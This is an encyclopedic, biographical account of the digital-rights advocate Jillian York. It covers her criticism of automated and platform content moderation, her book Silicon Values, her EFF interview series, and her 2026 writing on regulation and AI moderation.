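York's fullest case against automated moderation in these years is *Caught in the Net* (Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, 2019), which examines what happened to activists, satirists and witnesses when platforms tried to remove extremist content. York was one of its five named authors. EFF published the paper that May jointly with Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights violations in Syria, and WITNESS, which trains people to use video to defend human rights.

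They described two kinds of software. With the first, a company trains a program on examples of what it considers extremist, such as a large number of Islamic State videos, so that it can find similar material. Outsiders could not inspect the examples or audit the results. The second relies on hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. When a company labels an image as terrorist content, it adds the image's hash to a database so that software can recognise new uploads of the same image. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube introduced a shared database in 2016, and smaller companies use it too, so a mistake by one company can spread to the others. Law enforcement oversees the older databases of child abuse images, but the terrorism database had no outside supervision.

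There is no international definition of terrorism, and the American platforms were guided by the US government's list of foreign terrorist organisations. According to Al Jaloud and colleagues, US law did not require them to remove everything those groups posted. The companies' own rules were stricter, and they affected people who had nothing to do with the groups. In 2017 Facebook removed a group called "Independence for Chechnya!", although its own training manuals listed the movement as permitted. It also removed an Emirati journalist's picture of Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, under a rainbow flag. The journalist was mocking left-wing admirers of Hezbollah for overlooking its position on gay rights, but Facebook had told moderators to remove most images of terrorist leaders' faces. Both cases are evidence of bad moderation, but neither shows that software was responsible. A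 human moderator who followed the rule on faces would also have removed the picture of Nasrallah.

YouTube's software flagged videos of protests and attacks in Syria, and the company closed thousands of channels, including those of the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights and the Aleppo Media Center. Syrian Archive counted at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations that had become unavailable on YouTube between 2011 and May 2019. Of these, 381 showed air strikes on hospitals or other medical facilities.

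The total shows how much material was lost, but not how much of it software removed by mistake. It covers eight years, and Al Jaloud and colleagues did not separate automated decisions from those of human moderators. A few months earlier, WITNESS (2019) had blamed machine learning for "hundreds of thousands of false positives", a stronger claim than this count can support.

Courts had already begun to use such material. In February 2017 a Swedish court sentenced a former Syrian rebel to life in prison for his part in killing seven captured soldiers. Posts on Facebook and Twitter helped the court establish where and when the rebels had captured the soldiers, and that the killings took place only 41 hours later. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in 2017 and 2018 for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan accused of 33 killings. Its evidence for seven of the incidents came largely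 from videos on his social media profiles.

Better software would not have solved the problem in the al-Werfalli case, because a program that correctly identified his videos as violent propaganda would still have deleted evidence against him. A platform might have good reason to hide such a video from the public, but investigators would need a copy.

York also worried that laws would push companies further towards automation. The European Union was considering a regulation to penalise platforms that failed to act on terrorist content within an hour. She told WITNESS that it would "undoubtedly result in censorship of legitimate speech", because companies would make hasty decisions to avoid the penalties. A company would risk a fine for leaving up a terrorist video, but not for deleting a witness's video by mistake.

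### The argument from volume

The platforms answered that no human workforce could review everything. Facebook users were making 4.7 billion posts a day in 2016, a figure the project itself cited, and platforms that apologised for mistakes routinely said that their staff handled millions of reports a week. YouTube removed 33 million videos in 2018, or about 90,000 a day. EFF later recalled that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told US senators that year that 99 per cent of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content the company removed had been flagged by software before any person saw it.

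Zuckerberg's figure measures how early Facebook found the content it removed, not how often the company was right to remove it. No major platform published its error rate. Even a low rate would affect many people at this volume. If YouTube had been wrong about one in every hundred videos it removed in 2018, it would have taken down 330,000 by mistake.

York accepted that the volume was a problem, and in *jillian.york's Techdirt Profile* she called moderation "hard at any level and impossible at scale". She pointed out that newspapers make mistakes despite several layers of editors, so low-paid moderators with hourly quotas, let alone automated tools, could not be expected to get everything right. Her first report with Anderson had asked companies to hire more moderators and cover more languages, but she later put more weight on giving users a way to correct mistakes.

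The pandemic tested that position, because many moderators could no longer go to their offices. In April 2020 EFF responded to announcements by YouTube, Twitter and Facebook that they would rely more on software. It recognised that moderating from home could endanger users' privacy and moderators' mental health. It also welcomed some of the companies' precautions. YouTube would not issue strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, unless it was highly confident that a video broke the rules, and Twitter would suspend accounts only temporarily. Facebook would keep full-time employees on certain subjects, including terrorism.

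EFF objected mainly that software could not understand context and barely worked in some languages. It asked the companies to promise publicly that they would restore and expand human review after the crisis, and warned that emergency measures often stay in place after the emergency ends. Until then, it wanted them to follow the Santa Clara Principles by telling users why they had lost content, making appeals simple, and publishing data on removals. It also reminded companies operating in Europe that EU data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. York and McSherry returned to these arguments in 2026.

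Appeals are a practical way to handle the volume of decisions, because staff need to review only those that users contest. They work less well for the Syrian videos. Al Jaloud and colleagues noted that it is nearly impossible to restore a video if the person who uploaded it has died, is under arrest or has no access to email, all of which are common in war zones. Protecting those users' videos requires a safeguard before removal.

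## Silicon Values and her work since 2021

York collected a decade of such cases in *Silicon Values: The Future of Free Speech Under Surveillance Capitalism*, which Verso published in March 2021. The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff had popularised the term "surveillance capitalism" for a business model in which companies collect data about people's behaviour and profit from predicting it, mainly by selling advertising. *Silicon Values* describes how a few such companies came to decide what billions of people could say.

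### How companies came to set the rules

In the first chapter of *Silicon Values*, York asks readers to imagine a society that writes its laws in secret, changes them at any time, and leaves enforcement to poorly trained workers abroad or to machines. In this society, victims of a mistake can rarely get it corrected. York writes that such a society already exists on social media. By 2020 Facebook had more than 1.7 billion daily users, about 300 million more than the population of China. Much of the chapter appears on Perlego's page for the book.

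Her explanation starts with the Communications Decency Act, which the US Congress passed in 1996 to keep obscene material off the internet. The courts later found it unconstitutional, but Section 230 survived. Section 230 lets the victim of a harmful post sue the person who wrote it but almost never the service that hosts it. It also lets a service remove posts without losing that protection. Before then, a company that removed some posts could become liable for others it had missed.

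York supports Section 230's protection from lawsuits, since without it companies would have a reason to police their users more closely. She objects that unelected executives can change the rules on a whim and ban anyone for any reason. Even so, she told Laurie Clarke of the New Statesman that reforming Section 230 would be more likely to entrench the big companies than to hurt them. Facebook can afford lawsuits that would ruin a smaller competitor.

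She does not mind small sites having this freedom. A Jewish dating service need not admit Christians, and a knitting forum need not host political debate. She thinks the large platforms are different because their founders presented them as places for the free exchange of ideas and billions of people came to rely on them. American courts have not accepted that this creates a right to post. York cites *Marsh v. Alabama*, a 1946 decision in which the US Supreme Court applied constitutional limits to a privately owned town, and notes that courts had not yet extended it to the internet. Pixel Envy's review *Silicon Values* (2022) points to *Prager University v. Google*, in which a federal appeals court refused to apply *Marsh* to YouTube.

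York explained the book's title to Ethan Zuckerman, her friend and co-author, in Reimagining the Internet's *Jillian C. York Thinks Fighting Censorship Needs Platform Accountability*. In her view, the platforms' rules on speech reflect the beliefs of a few privileged executives rather than the standards of human rights law or the First Amendment to the US Constitution. She said these executives favour political expression over every other kind, do not weigh harm, and are prudish about sex.

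Later in the same interview she accused the platforms of exporting American ideology, and called this colonialism. The two charges are compatible if "American" means the country's social attitudes rather than its law, since the First Amendment protects a lot of nudity that Facebook bans. York also guessed that a German Facebook would have allowed nudity and banned swastikas. It would then have exported German attitudes, so the problem is applying one set of rules to everyone, wherever the company comes from.

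### Egypt, Lebanon and nudity

Facebook had removed the "We Are All Khaled Said" page because its administrators, who had good reason to stay anonymous, were not using their real names. York, Zuckerman and others complained, and the company restored the page after a woman willing to use her own name stepped in. The page then helped call the protests of 25 January 2011, and Facebook soon took credit for its part in the revolution. Wael Ghonim, one of the administrators, worked for Google, and York believed his Silicon Valley connections had helped save the page.

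Activists had rescued Wael Abbas's YouTube account in 2007, but when Twitter closed his account in 2017, with a decade of his work on it, a campaign to restore it failed. Egyptian state security arrested him in 2018. York wrote that his government had got its way "with the cooperation of two of the world's biggest social media platforms", Twitter and Facebook. The bans suited the government, and the official newspaper *Al-Ahram* reported them favourably, but neither fact establishes that Egypt asked for them.

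In Lebanon the problem was that platforms relied on the American list of terrorist organisations. Hezbollah is on the list, but it is also an important political party. York told Zuckerman that removing the group's own posts would be "slightly reasonable", but that most platforms also removed much of what other people said about it. Other Lebanese parties have been involved in violence too, so companies that follow the list end up favouring some parties over others.

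Two of the book's ten chapters deal with nudity and sex, a subject that some people on the left told York was unimportant. She disagreed because platforms' nudity rules affect breastfeeding mothers, people who have had mastectomies, artists and sex workers. The rules also force companies to decide which nipples are female, as Instagram had to do with a trans woman who was documenting her transition. A departing Facebook employee told York that without the company's nudity ban, people's feeds would be full of nipples. York argued that a company with software that recognises nudity could let each user decide whether to see it.

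That would work for nudity, because the person who might be offended controls the switch, but it would do little about incitement, which endangers people whether or not they see it. York noted that the platforms eagerly complied with French and German hate speech laws, while Facebook failed to act on the hatred that contributed to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

### Reviews and the main objection

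Reviewers mostly praised the book as an introduction written from experience. In Library Journal, Jessie Lambertson called it "a solid entry point". York's *Silicon Values* page includes favourable extracts from reviews, among them one by Robert Gorwa in the LA Review of Books, who found the book an accessible history of how commercial moderation developed. Gorwa researches platform regulation and has given a talk with York.

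Reviewers disagreed about York's remedies. Vanessa Baird of New Internationalist thought her proposals clear and democratic, listing independent content moderation, social inclusion, and a movement of users against the companies. Pixel Envy called *Silicon Values* "not a book about solutions" and wanted smaller platforms and more use of open protocols, which let separate services exchange messages as email providers do. York's comments lend some support to Pixel Envy's view. She told Zuckerman that companies should hire people who had grown up in the countries concerned and give regional offices real control over decisions, but she doubted that anyone could moderate well for billions of users.

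Karlin Lillington's review in The Irish Times was the most critical. She praised York's first-hand knowledge of activists but complained that the book never properly explored surveillance capitalism, despite its subtitle. Lambertson, however, recommended it as a work on that subject. Lillington's complaint fits the way York described the book to Zuckerman. York explained the platforms' rules mainly by their executives' beliefs, pressure from governments, and what made money or good publicity, all of which would also apply to a company that collected no personal data.

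Lillington's other, more serious objection was that York at times seemed to reject limits on speech, yet also blamed platforms for leaving hatred online. York explained only near the end that she had changed her mind. She had once thought that platforms should hardly moderate at all, a view she now called naïve, and that the best answer to hateful speech was to expose it to scrutiny. Her view changed because of "freedom of reach", the ability of a hateful post to spread to millions of people within moments.

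Part of the apparent contradiction comes from her use of the word "censorship". In the first chapter, York defines it as any restriction an authority places on expression, including restrictions she supports, such as the ban on images of child sexual abuse. When she calls a removal censorship, she therefore does not necessarily mean that it was wrong. She also credits Germany for publishing its speech laws, so that people who break them know what they are doing.

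It is consistent to accuse a company of removing both too much and too little, because a company that understands a language badly will delete innocent posts and miss hateful ones. Stricter moderation would catch more hatred but also delete more innocent posts. York and her EFF colleague Corynne McSherry gave an example in July 2026, from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked from Facebook's parent company, Meta. The company's software for detecting terrorism had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time", while the company missed many posts that broke its own rules on hate speech. The figure presumably means that 77 per cent of the Arabic posts deleted as terrorism were nonviolent, not that the software deleted 77 per cent of all nonviolent Arabic posts.

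Favouritism can also produce both errors. According to York, Facebook moderators in Dublin tried without success in 2015 to warn the company about making exceptions for American politics while it censored political posts from other countries.

York's answer is weaker when a moderator cannot tell whether a post is dangerous. The moderator must then risk either removing a harmless post or leaving up a dangerous one, and York offers no rule for choosing. When Clarke asked her about such harms, she said that Donald Trump's tweets might have done real damage, but that people calling for removals should also consider whom those removals would hurt. Her worry about reach suggests a compromise, in which a platform leaves a post up but stops recommending it. That would also need safeguards. In a 2019 article republished on Techdirt, York counted "downranking", or showing a post to fewer people, as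 content moderation, and complained that users had no way to appeal some of the subtler penalties.

### London, Speaking Freely and teaching

York is still a director at EFF. According to her EFF staff page, she organises coalitions, researches and writes about free expression, and leads an interview series called Speaking Freely. EFF and York's own biography, which she updated in or after February 2026, both place her in London. Neither source gives a date for the move, but she was still living in Germany when she gave interviews about the book in 2021, so she moved between then and 2026. Undated biographies published by College of Europe and the Berlin conference re:publica still list her in Berlin, and York writes in her own biography that she sings and plays saxophone in a Berlin band.

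EFF's *Speaking Freely* interviews are meant to show how people in different countries understand free expression, and how censorship, including the censorship of hate speech, can affect marginalised groups. York conducts many of them, and EFF colleagues conduct others. She spoke to Carolina Are, a researcher at Northumbria University who studies how people misuse Instagram's and TikTok's reporting tools against posts that come close to breaking the rules. York had suspected Facebook users of similar campaigns in 2010. She also discussed protection for artists with Emma Shapiro, an American artist in Spain whose pictures of her own body are regularly removed by platforms.

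The guests include Ron Deibert, a co-founder of the OpenNet Initiative and one of York's mentors, and Zuckerman, Rebecca MacKinnon and Sami Ben Gharbia, who worked with her at Global Voices. All the guests believe that restricting expression can keep people from participating fully in society, so the series is more useful for learning how censorship works in different places than for hearing arguments for it.

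York is also a visiting professor at the College of Europe's Natolin campus in Warsaw. She previously taught on another Natolin programme, on a University of Texas course in Portugal, and at a Central European University summer school on internet governance. She sits on the board of Digital Rights Advocacy Uganda and advises the Open Tech Fund, which supports anti-censorship technology, and the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation. Her own biography also lists the International Free Expression Project. From 2014 to 2023 she served on the council of IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups. She appears in Alex Winter's documentary *The YouTube Effect* and co-hosts a podcast, The Internet of Humans.

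### From blocking websites to regulating platforms

For the fifteenth anniversary of the Arab uprisings, EFF published a five-part series on what had become of the internet as a place for dissent. In *Digital Hopes, Real Power*, York (2026) argued that governments had moved from crude network filtering to control through law and platforms. A government that objects to a YouTube video can now prosecute the person who posted it, or threaten YouTube with fines until it removes the video, instead of blocking the site.

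Egypt was her main example. A 2018 law lets the authorities block websites that threaten "national security" or the economy, and jail people for visiting them. It also prohibits material that offends public morals or family values, and a court used it to sentence the belly dancer Sama El Masry to three years in prison. About four in five countries now have cybercrime laws. Many have legitimate uses, so their number alone is weak evidence of repression. York's evidence from particular prosecutions is stronger. In 2018, for example, a Bahraini court sentenced the human rights campaigner Nabeel Rajab to five years for tweets about civilian deaths in Yemen.

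York also wrote, citing transparency reports, that many platforms had complied with more removal requests since 2011. The increase could reflect more requests as well as a greater willingness to obey them. Governments also still use older methods, such as network shutdowns. In an April article, York reported that authorities had cut off or restricted the internet 304 times in 54 countries in 2024, a record.

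Egyptian authorities re-arrested the writer Alaa Abd El Fattah, one of the country's best-known prisoners, in 2019 after he shared a Facebook post about torture. President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi pardoned him on 22 September 2025. EFF belonged to the coalition that campaigned for him and considered public pressure decisive, but its account of the campaign does not mention York.

### European and British rules

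York distrusts government control but does not oppose all regulation. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms to explain their removals to users and report publicly on their moderation. EFF (2024) favours rules on notice and explanation if they respect fundamental rights. But it objected in August 2024 when Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, used the Act to warn X, formerly Twitter, about its duties during far-right riots in Britain and before a live conversation between Elon Musk and Trump. With two other organisations, EFF replied that unless Breton clarified what he meant by "systemic risks", his letter looked like serious overreach.

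In a re:publica talk with Gorwa and Svea Windwehr, York called transparency reports "a fundamentally broken tool" and argued that the Act would not fix them. She and her co-authors had already questioned the value of such reports in 2019, although the Santa Clara Principles had asked companies to publish the kind of figures found in these reports. Her criticism did not address the Act's rule on explanations, which resembles what she and her co-authors had recommended.

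She has been more hostile to British policy. In June 2026 the UK government announced a social media ban for under-16s, starting in spring 2027. In *The UK's New Under-16 Social Media Ban*, published on EFF's website on 19 June and republished by Techdirt in July, Collings and York (2026) opposed the plan. They pointed out that a platform cannot exclude children without checking everyone's age, and that no reliable way of doing this protects users' privacy. They added that even with a private method, teenagers would lose educational videos on YouTube, notices of local events on Facebook, and contact with distant relatives.

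The argument about age checks is the stronger of the two because it holds for adults no matter how harmful social media is to children. To support their headline claim that the ban will do more harm than it prevents, Collings and York would need to estimate both the harm it does and the harm it prevents. They cited scientific doubts about the work of Jonathan Haidt, the American psychologist who has campaigned for such bans. Those doubts weaken the case that the ban would help, but do not show how much harm it would do.

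### AI and moderation

York's fullest recent statement on artificial intelligence is a pair of articles she and McSherry published with EFF on 7 and 10 July 2026. In 2020, EFF had asked platforms to treat their greater use of automated moderation as temporary. In the 2026 articles, York and McSherry accepted that it was permanent and asked under what conditions companies should use it.

York and McSherry saw one clear benefit in moderation software, which could spare badly paid moderators from watching horrific material. But the benefit was incomplete, because the people who label examples to train the software have to look at similar material. Better models might also make fewer mistakes, but York and McSherry thought it was too early to tell.

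Languages with little training data were a particular concern, because software copies any errors in the examples it learns from. York and McSherry cited 2025 research by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inaccurate and inconsistent labels in data for Kiswahili and Maghrebi Arabic, the group of dialects that includes Moroccan Arabic. One reason was that companies hired too few people who spoke those languages.

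Six of their eight recommendations in the second EFF article were for companies. Software should help human moderators but not replace them, and people should decide appeals. Companies should disclose when they use automation, audit it and any outside suppliers for bias, and publish assessments of its effects on human rights. Lawmakers should not require automated moderation or dictate how platforms are designed. These limits would still allow a law requiring appeals or audits.

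In 2026, York and McSherry asked for weaker appeal rights than EFF had in 2019. York's 2019 Techdirt article had proposed keeping a post online, except in urgent cases, until its author had been able to appeal. She and McSherry instead recommended a prompt appeal after removal, which many witnesses in war zones cannot make. Regular audits would help those witnesses more, and the two wanted companies to pay particular attention to conflict zones.

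The only mention of generative AI was a brief reference to ChatGPT's poor results in several less-resourced languages. York's writing on AI is mainly about its effects on speech. She has said little about AI safety or alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.
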